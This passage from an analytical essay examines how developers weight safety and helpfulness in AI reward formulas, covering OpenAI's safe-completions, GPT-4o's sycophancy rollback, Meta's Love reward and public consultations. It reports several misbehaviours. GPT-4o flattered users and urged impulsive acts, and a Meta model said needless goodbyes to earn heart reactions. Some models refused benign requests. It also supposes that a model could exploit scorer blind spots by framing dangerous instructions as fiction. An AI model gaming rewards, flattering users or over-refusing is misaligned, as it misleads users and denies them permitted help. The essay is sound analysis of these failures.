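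The formula compares scores from two different models as if they measured the same thing, and neither step fixes this. On an untagged prompt, a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, which is higher than the 0.05 that a harmless but useless answer gets for a helpfulness score of 0.05. Normalization doesn't change that order.

### When only safety counts

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, describes what happens when safety is the whole reward, as it nearly is on Llama 2's tagged prompts. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts with two different rewards. One paid 1 point if a safety classifier passed the response and nothing otherwise. The other paid the helpfulness score, but capped it at −5 for a refusal and at −10 for an unsafe response. These are the results when the model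 answered without reasoning first:

| Reward | Safe (WildGuard classifier) | Safe (Qwen3-235B as judge) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Helpfulness with caps | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. If the refusal rate was calculated over all 2,210, the safety-only model must have refused at least 64% of the benign prompts.

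The capped reward looks like a good tradeoff on WildGuard's scores, which show a safety loss of about 2 points, but the other judge's scores show a loss of 13 points. The cap also applied to refusals of harmful requests, so the model had to write a safe response other than a refusal. OpenAI's method for GPT-5 has a similar aim.

### GPT-5's product

OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 had learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, then answer fully or refuse. That made it sensitive to wording. It worked out the battery, wire length and current needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away when a user phrased the request as an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same details began by asking how to light the charge at a distance.

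In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI's researchers instead score what the model writes:

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between if it is a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can earn it directly by doing the task, or indirectly by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. GPT-5 declined to give the firing details but suggested the manufacturer's data sheets and certified firing systems, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. A bare refusal would have been just as safe but earned a lower reward.

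### Testing safe-completions

The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with the old refusal training and one with safe-completions. They compared the two on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four responses to each prompt. A language model graded the responses for safety against OpenAI's policy, and graded the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

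The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point more helpful on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts comes partly from the design of the scale and the reward. A flat refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, and the new reward system rewards the model for giving the advice instead of the refusal.

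GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so this comparison is less informative about the method.

Human reviewers provide a more independent check. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts, mostly without the benefit of OpenAI's automated assumptions, since they never saw its policy and applied their own idea of what was safe:

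| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

(Ties make up the rest of the last column.) The reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when weighing safety and helpfulness together.

The remaining failures were milder. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating a third less often to the safe-completion model in the matched pair than to its counterpart, and half as often to GPT-5 as to o3. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. On the main set of prompts, severe failures also became rarer as a share of all responses. This matters because a model can lower the severe share of its unsafe responses by adding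 many trivial failures, and the matched safe-completion model did fail slightly more often on malicious requests about illegal activity.

### How much is due to the formula?

These results support a set of changes, of which the formula is only one. The safe-completion model also learned from different written examples, which showed full answers, partial answers at a safe level of detail, and refusals with alternatives. OpenAI had rewritten its policy on wrongdoing too. The old policy depended on whether the user was seeking instructions, while the new one depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier. A question about how car thieves work can now get a broad overview, so some of the extra helpfulness may come from a policy that permits more.

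The comparison model's reward depended on whether it had refused correctly, not on a weighted sum of h and s, so the experiment can't show that multiplying them works better than adding them. To test this, OpenAI would need a third model trained with the same examples, policy and graders but a reward of w_h·h + w_s·s. Giving credit for indirect help may well be responsible for most of the improvement, and a sum could include that credit as easily as a product.

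### How the product trades

The product gives no reward for a severe violation, but it still lets helpfulness make up for a minor one. A complete answer with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.5) gets a reward of 0.5, the same as a fully safe answer that is half as helpful (h = 0.5, s = 1). If the best safe alternative has a helpfulness score of only 0.4, training favours the minor violation. That is looser than the researchers' stated aim of "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints".

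The exchange rate depends on where the response already stands. For small changes,

helpfulness needed to offset one lost unit of safety = h / s

When helpfulness h is 1 and safety s is 0.5, a unit of safety is worth two units of helpfulness. When h is 0.2 and s is 1, it is worth a fifth of a unit. A response that is already unsafe therefore needs a large gain in helpfulness to offset a further loss of safety. That is sensible, but the reason for giving safety less value in an unhelpful response is less obvious.

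Doubling every safety score doubles every reward and doesn't change the ranking, so the product avoids the problem of units that affects sums. But it is sensitive to the scores given to borderline cases, so the grading instructions affect the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness as a weight would. If the instructions score a minor violation at 0.8 instead of 0.5, a complete answer with such a violation beats every safe answer with a helpfulness score below 0.8, rather than only those below 0.5.

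Zero is also a mild punishment for a severe violation, because a perfectly safe response with no value earns 0 too. Suppose the model can't tell whether a full answer will count as a severe violation. The full answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, while a refusal with good alternatives always earns 0.4. Answering has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of failure is below 60%. The respondent in the swing-weighting interview, who minded one dangerous answer as much as 30 refusals, would have switched to refusing at about 3%.

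Training should make such doubtful cases rarer, as the model learns what the graders reject. A developer who wants to penalize severe violations more heavily can make their reward negative. For example, *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, gives unsafe answers a fixed penalty and scores safe ones for helpfulness.

### Exponents and sharpness

The product has its own version of weights:

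r = h^a × s^b

Offsetting one lost unit of safety now takes (b/a) × (h/s) units of helpfulness. With a = 1 and b = 2, the complete answer with a minor violation earns 0.25 and no longer ties with the half-helpful safe one. Leaving out the exponents sets both to 1, which is as much a choice as giving two components equal weights.

Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, tried a range of exponents. They left the language model unchanged and trained a small agent to keep adjusting its system prompt until the answer was good enough. With q for quality, the agent's reward was

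r = q^(αβ) × s^((1 − α)β)

where α is quality's share of the exponents and β is the overall sharpness. The reward dropped to zero if any critical safety score fell below a threshold such as 0.8. These are the final scores for one model with little safety training of its own:

| Sharpness β | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.701 | 0.813 | 0.712 |
| 2 | 0.761 | 0.791 | 0.716 | 0.795 |
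| 5 | 0.812 | 0.741 | 0.761 | 0.751 |
| 10 | 0.822 | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.672 |
| 15 | 0.704 | 0.741 | 0.751 | 0.712 |

Orme and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and β = 10, which makes the reward q⁶ × s⁴. The case for that setting is weak, because scores above 0.8 appear in several parts of the table with no clear pattern, and the highest score is 0.011 above the second highest.

The bigger problem is that the performance score is the reward itself. With α at 0.6, an answer with a quality of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6 scores about 0.77 at β = 1 and about 0.07 at β = 10. If the table scores each setting with its own α and β, the scores are on different scales. If it scores every setting with the chosen α and β, the chosen setting had the advantage of being trained on the formula used to test it.

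Sharpness changes which risks are worth taking, even though it doesn't change which of two known responses scores higher. A higher β looks stricter because it lowers the reward for mediocre answers, but this makes risking a safety violation more attractive. Suppose a cautious answer has q = 0.8 and s = 1, and a bolder one scores 1 if it passes the safety threshold and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 0.6, the cautious answer scores 0.87 at β = 1, so the bolder one is worth trying only if its chance of failing is below 13%. At β = 10, the cautious answer scores only 0.26, so the bolder one is worth trying even with a chance of failing of up to 74%.

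### Strict priority for safety

The four invented responses below show how strict priority, under which helpfulness only breaks ties in safety, differs from the other forms:

| Response | h | s | Llama 2, untagged | Llama 2, tagged | Product | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, minor violation | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 3rd |
| Safe partial answer | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1st |
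| Flat refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 2nd |
| Dangerous answer | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 4th |

Only strict priority ranks the partial answer first, with no ties, and the dangerous answer last in every case like this one. Both the product and Llama 2's untagged rule rank the dangerous answer above the flat refusal.

Strict priority lets a tiny gain in safety outweigh everything else, and even its advocates don't seem to want that. *SPA* applies the rule to pairs of a model's own responses, but each pair's influence on training grows with the gap between the two responses' summed scores. If one response scores 9 for safety and 4 for helpfulness, and the other scores 6 and 7, both add up to 13. The pair then has no influence, although it is exactly the sort of pair for which someone would adopt strict priority.

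On prompts from a safety dataset called WildGuard, a Llama model trained with SPA scored 8.85 for harmlessness and 6.22 for helpfulness. The same model scored 9.79 and 3.20 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Going by these averages, a developer who gave harmlessness strict priority would have to choose the supervised fine-tuned model. Most developers would choose the SPA model, which means they would give up 0.94 points of harmlessness to gain 3.02 points of helpfulness.

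Strict priority is more practical when safety is a yes-or-no label, because many responses then tie on safety. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses such a rule as a simple baseline. The rule selects the more helpful response if both are harmless, and the more harmless one otherwise.

A weighted sum can also keep unsafe answers from outscoring safe ones. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), on models that handle images and text, scores safety as 0 or 1 and makes that score dominate helpfulness, efficiency and a penalty for refusing benign requests. If safety is worth 10 points and the other terms together can shift the total by at most 5, every safe answer outscores every unsafe one. But a yes-or-no label penalizes all unsafe answers equally, so unlike GPT-5's graded score, it gives the model no incentive to make its failures milder.

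### When the safety scorer is wrong

All these rankings assume that the safety score is right. Its errors have different costs under each form:

| Form | A harmless answer scores too low | A dangerous answer scores too high |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untagged | No cost above 0.15; below it, the answer loses its whole helpfulness reward | Above 0.15, it earns its full helpfulness reward |
| Llama 2, tagged | Any safer-looking answer beats it, including a refusal | It beats every answer with a lower safety score |
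| Product | It loses reward in proportion to the error | It gains reward in proportion to the error |
| Strict priority | Any safer-looking answer beats it, including a refusal | It beats every answer with a lower safety score, and wins ties if it is more helpful |

Small random scoring errors do the most damage under strict priority. Suppose two answers are equally safe, with helpfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and the safety scores are off by about 0.05 either way. Strict priority then picks the less helpful answer half the time. The product would pick the less helpful answer only if its safety score came out 1.8 times as high as the other's, which almost never happens. To limit this problem, SPA discards prompts on which the model's scores for its own responses vary too much. The researchers had found that a weak model's scores agreed much less with GPT-4o's when such prompts were included.

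Some apparent errors are disagreements about policy. The Qwen3Guard classifier has a "controversial" label for cases on which reasonable policies differ. On the ToxicChat prompt set, one version had an F1 score of 66.2 when the researchers counted controversial prompts as unsafe and 80.9 when they counted them as safe. On the Aegis set, the same change lowered the score from 90.9 to 75.3. A developer who tunes a cut-off on someone else's test set also adopts that test set's policy.

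Consistent misses are the most dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them during training. Suppose the 45% of unsafe responses that got past Llama 2's cut-off were mostly framed as fiction. A model trained on that reward could learn to put dangerous instructions into stories. The product and strict priority would reward this too, because the scorer would still rate the answers as safe. A safety margin like the one Chittepu and colleagues use for average costs would help when the scorer is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. To address this, Meta collected new human judgements every week on responses from its latest models and retrained the reward models on them. That is expensive, but it probably does more for safety than any choice between these formulas.

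### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI has kept the approach, at least in name. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section headed "Safe Completions", as do *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (both October 2026). The Astra card and its addendum also cover "Agentic Safe Completions".

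The name would fit many rewards, including a product with a larger exponent on safety or one with a negative score for severe violations. The formula h × s is firm evidence of how OpenAI trained GPT-5 in 2025, but only a reasonable guess about how it trains its models now.

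## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a new reward term upsets the balance

The published formula for GPT-5 has only two scores, but OpenAI trains its models on many rewards and often experiments with new ones. In April 2025 it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

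### The update and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the relative weighting of several signals shapes ChatGPT's behaviour. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version praised users lavishly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring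 an earlier version, which took about a day.

The update changed several things at once, including how OpenAI used feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't disclose the weights, what the primary signal measured, or how it turned ratings into a score. It also didn't report training the same model without the ratings, which would have shown how much they contributed. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that the teams who examined the update found they had "weighted too heavily" the exchanges that users liked.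 The phrase could refer to a weight in the reward or to the share of training examples made up of those exchanges.

User feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. But reinforcement learning can still increase sycophancy. In one of the models, OLMo 3, a later reinforcement learning stage raised the rate of agreement with users' stated opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

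### How a new term reverses a preference

Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 0.6 points higher. (All the numbers in this subsection are invented.) If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and feedback has a weight of w, the candid answer leads by

0.4 − 0.6w

At w = 0.5, the flattering answer's reward is still 0.1 lower than the other answer's. When w is above two thirds, the flattering answer gets the higher reward and training makes it more likely, even though the weight on the primary signal is unchanged.

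OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and separate tests can miss a reversal like this. If three adjustments each favour flattery by 0.15 points, the candid answer keeps a lead of 0.25 with any one of them and 0.1 with any two. With all three it trails by 0.05. (Memory and fresher data aren't reward terms, so their real effects need not add up this neatly.)

A new term can also change the exchange rate between two old ones. Suppose a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 2. Users tend to like helpful answers and dislike refusals, so let the feedback score rise by half a point for each point of helpfulness and fall by half a point for each point of safety. Adding it with a weight of 1 gives

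h + 2s + (0.5h − 0.5s) = 1.5h + 1.5s

Before the change, two points of helpfulness made up for one lost point of safety, but now one point is enough. To restore the old rate, the developer would have to raise the safety weight from 2 to 3.5.

### Meta's "Love" reward

Researchers at Meta published the weights for a similar change. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they kept helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and added a reward model that predicted whether a user would attach a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to a response. They then gave three versions of the model to real users:

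| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both new versions also scored lower on safety, by similar amounts. People often send a heart as they end a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

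The drop in helpfulness is surprising because the researchers found that Love and helpfulness scores usually rose together. Adding the Love reward may have diluted the other two. If only the relative sizes of the weights matter, adding a weight of 0.3 for Love cuts helpfulness's share of the total from 70% to 54%, and safety's from 30% to 23%. Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so training on Love left less training for helpfulness and safety.

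Safety and Love conflicted because the Love model gave low scores to some correct refusals. Filtering the model's training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the existing safety reward to counteract the low scores. They didn't try raising the safety reward's weight, so we don't know whether that would have prevented the loss.

### Why OpenAI released the update

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. A test that counted only hearts would have picked the Meta model that kept saying goodbye.

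OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The new reward had trained the model to earn good ratings, so the tests were not an independent check on that reward. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Results from OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good.

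However, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". No release test measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users rather than flattering answers to well-meaning users.

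Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

Even a vague warning deserved more weight than the A/B result, because a sycophantic model should do well in an A/B test. Suppose that one update in five is sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 15% of the others. Their unease then raises the chance of sycophancy from 20% to 50%. If 80% of sycophantic updates win their A/B tests and only 50% of the others do, a win raises the chance again, to about 62%. (This assumes that the testers' unease and the A/B result are otherwise unrelated.)

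The rollback didn't solve the whole problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored March version was itself sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer who compares each update only with the previous one can miss a gradual change like this, so release tests also need a fixed limit on sycophancy.

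### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, improve its tests of adherence to the Model Spec, let some users opt in to early "alpha" tests, and explain the known limitations of each update.

The evidence is strongest for the sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that sycophantic replies to prompts written to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%, and that four new optional personalities met an internal standard for sycophancy. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reported that later in August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users found it too formal, and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Testing for sycophancy is the right kind of check to run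 after a change made to please users.

Tests for related problems took longer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and another for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had launched its August model without these tests and ran them on it later. On emotional reliance, 50.7% of that model's responses were acceptable, compared with 97.6% after an October update. On psychosis and mania, the share rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these percentages don't measure performance in ordinary use. Most scores on OpenAI's older tests also improved with the October version, but the rate of made-up answers on a factual quiz rose from 49% to 52%.

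OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list known limitations for some updates but not others. The note for the April 2025 update mentioned improvements to memory and problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but no limitations. The note for a voice update that June listed known limitations, but several short notes on chat updates in 2026 list none. The notes don't mention an opt-in alpha test. They record that in June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week, because automated monitoring had found an increase in flagged content. That version was meant to improve response length, so an apparently harmless aim again had an unwanted side effect that the release tests missed.

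None of these documents describes a launch that OpenAI blocked over a behaviour problem, though companies would seldom announce one.

### Goblins from a personality reward

OpenAI traced a stranger case, involving one of the optional personalities, to a single reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of uses of the word, which works out at about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

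To find the cause, OpenAI compared training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This comparison is firmer evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, because it shows what one reward favoured.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but the model also mentioned goblins more often without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's own responses had also gone into later training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which used the words even more, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex.

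Goblins are harmless, but a reward that slightly favoured unsafe answers could make those answers spread in the same way, and removing the reward from the formula wouldn't undo what the model had already learned.

### Setting all the weights again

Developers who add a term to a reward should therefore re-examine all the weights, including those they didn't mean to change. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that each added component gives the model something new to exploit. For example, the agent in *What Broke & Why* could neglect correctness and collect easier points from the other four terms.

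Developers can make a first check before any training. They need pairs of responses whose proper order people have already agreed on, including candid and flattering answers. Wherever the new term favours the worse response, the order flips at a weight of

w = (better response's lead under the old reward) / (worse response's lead on the new term)

In the earlier example, this threshold is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the old weights stay fixed, the lowest threshold across all the pairs is the limit for the new weight. If the new term would be useless at a weight that low, the developer can refit all the weights together, as Mu and colleagues do with their ranked examples. The developer can also make the new reward conditional. The Meta researchers suggest counting Love only when the helpfulness score is high, which should stop the model from earning hearts with needless goodbyes.

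The next check is to train the model with several weights on the new term, including zero, and measure the behaviours that the term might encourage. These should include sycophancy, even if the new term has nothing to do with user ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes 40 training runs that each emphasized or suppressed some value, such as mentorship. Of the 20 runs that emphasized a value, 19 produced a model more sycophantic than a neutral baseline, and all 20 that suppressed one produced a less sycophantic model. Most of the differences were small enough that each could be due to chance, but their consistency across runs suggests a real effect.

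If an old score falls, the developer should try raising its weight before lowering the weight on the new term. Software can help adjust the weights. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a language model proposed new reward weights for a racing agent after each round of training. The agent reached a success rate of 80%, compared with 94% for an agent trained with weights set by a human expert.

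That work began from the observation that changing a game can make its old reward weights wrong, even if the reward stays the same. Memory may have had this effect on ChatGPT. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so a weight that limited flattery well enough before the model could remember its users might be too low afterwards.

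## Public consultations on model behaviour: who should decide the trade-off

OpenAI's thumbs-up reward gave users some influence over GPT-4o, but nobody had asked them how much candour they would give up for a friendlier answer. In 2023 Anthropic collected principles from members of the public on how a model should behave, and in 2025 OpenAI collected the public's rankings of model responses. Neither company asked people how much helpfulness they would give up for more safety, so employees decided that trade-off.

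### Anthropic's public constitution

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. A grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and the reward model is trained on those choices. Anthropic's employees had written the principles for its model Claude, but *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, to get a list from the public instead.

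The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. Moderators cut the 1,127 statements participants submitted to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that the training method couldn't meet, such as having the AI report crimes.

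Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a consensus score:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The cut-off was 0.723, which kept as many distinct ideas (95) as Anthropic's own constitution contained.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this, because it gives the smaller group (386 people) as much weight as the larger one (708). If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 88% support overall but scores only 0.69, so it fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

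But selecting for consensus removes much of the information a developer would need to set a weight. One statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were rejected because the two groups disagreed about them. People can agree that an assistant should be helpful and harmless, and still disagree about what it should do when it can't be both.

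Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo ratings are based on people's choices between two models, so a 22-point lead means that people would pick Anthropic's version as the more harmless about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference "only just" significant, while Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* reported no significant difference. The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It also explained at length why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

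The participants had no say in how much harmlessness counted against helpfulness. Anthropic's staff chose that weight, even for the model with the public's constitution. The first versions of both models were so cautious that one answered "hey" by apologizing for its "inappropriate and harmful" earlier responses. Anthropic traced this to the large share of harmlessness data used to train the reward model. Guided by human evaluations, the team reduced the weight on that data and reported that the weighting mattered "a lot more than we anticipated".

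Editing the list affected the balance too. The word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution, and an idea that appears in more principles guides more of the grader's decisions. The team merged similar public statements so that repetition wouldn't give any idea extra influence. Merging also hid how many people had suggested the same idea, and the team wasn't sure it was the right choice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every principle equal weight, although people probably care about some more than others, and left conflicts between principles "up to the model".

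### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec reflects participants' views, because GPT-5 had already learned from human preferences and could have matched the participants for that reason.

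Researchers turned the larger disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants. The adopted changes were due in the next version of the Spec, so the survey measured agreement with the old text, not how the new text affected any model.

Ranking responses can reveal a trade-off if the responses differ in the right ways, but OpenAI says that participants judged behaviours "in isolation". Someone could approve of erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI did consider such wider effects in its internal review, including the risk of mass manipulation.

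The survey also collected numbers that look more like weights. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated criteria for each response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Its criteria included warning about legal penalties and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone.

Participants rated how much they cared about each criterion, which is close to the direct-importance method that did worst in Fischer's experiments, so a 10 and a 5 may show only which criterion matters more, not by how much. The ratings do carry some information. When 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts, they preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings are useful for finding out why people like a response, but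 they are a weak basis for deciding how much of one criterion to trade for another.

### Consultations published in 2026

Newer projects have reached more people or covered newer products, but they provide little more evidence of how people would trade safety against helpfulness. In December 2025, Anthropic used software to interview Claude users in 159 countries. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports their hopes and fears.

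Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, describes a November 2025 meeting of 503 people from India and the United States, organised with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and several other companies. The guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where they see the most value in them. Stanford has announced a wider forum for 2026. The Collective Intelligence Project has joined the effort, and its announcement, *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, includes the question of how to trade off convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight. That is the right kind of question, but a useful answer would have to specify how much privacy people would give up for a given gain in speed.

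Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a way to consult people more often by having AI agents represent 746 people in discussions of AI policy. Most participants would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

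In the same project, agents had more influence when they were instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. If a developer used such agents to set a safety weight, people who write prompts well would have more than their fair share of influence over the decision.

### Who bears the costs

Mu and colleagues left open who the stakeholders behind a safety policy should be. This matters partly because a needless refusal hurts the user, who notices it immediately, while much of the harm from a dangerous answer falls on people who never see the conversation, such as a woman whose ex-husband has hidden a tracker in her car.

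The respondent in the swing-weighting interview considered helping one stalker as bad as refusing 30 women. If users bear only a tenth of the harm from dangerous answers and consider only the harm to themselves, they will put the number at 3 instead of 30. By that ratio, the model should refuse an ambiguous question only if at least 25% of the people asking it are stalkers, rather than about 3%. Users often care about other people, so the real gap may be smaller. Even so, a developer who learns only from users' ratings will probably set the safety weight too low.

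This division has exceptions. Bad advice about drug doses usually hurts the person who asked, and refusing to answer a nurse's question can hurt a patient.

### Five candidates for the decision

**Engineers** know the scale of each score, and they can see what a weight does and correct it within days. No public panel would have predicted that a model would apologize in reply to "hey". But when engineers tune a weight until the model looks right, they can choose an exchange rate without stating it, as the teams behind the driving rewards did. Nobody outside the team can then know about the choice or object to it.

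**An internal policy or safety body** can at least write down its decision. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, and OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Such a body can also use confidential evidence about misuse. But it works for a company that gains from popular products and doesn't bear most of the harm. Outside advice only partly corrects this when the company picks the advisers, as with the faith leaders whom AI executives have been consulting, according to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026).

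Austin (2026) argues against leaving such decisions to executives in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman and that most people wouldn't accept the trade. The first point is strong, but the polls cited for the second don't measure how much harm people would accept for how much benefit. They found that 57% of Americans want immediate federal regulation and 63% want a pause in AI development and data-centre construction. Any developer that releases a useful model, even one more cautious than OpenAI, accepts some risk of harm.

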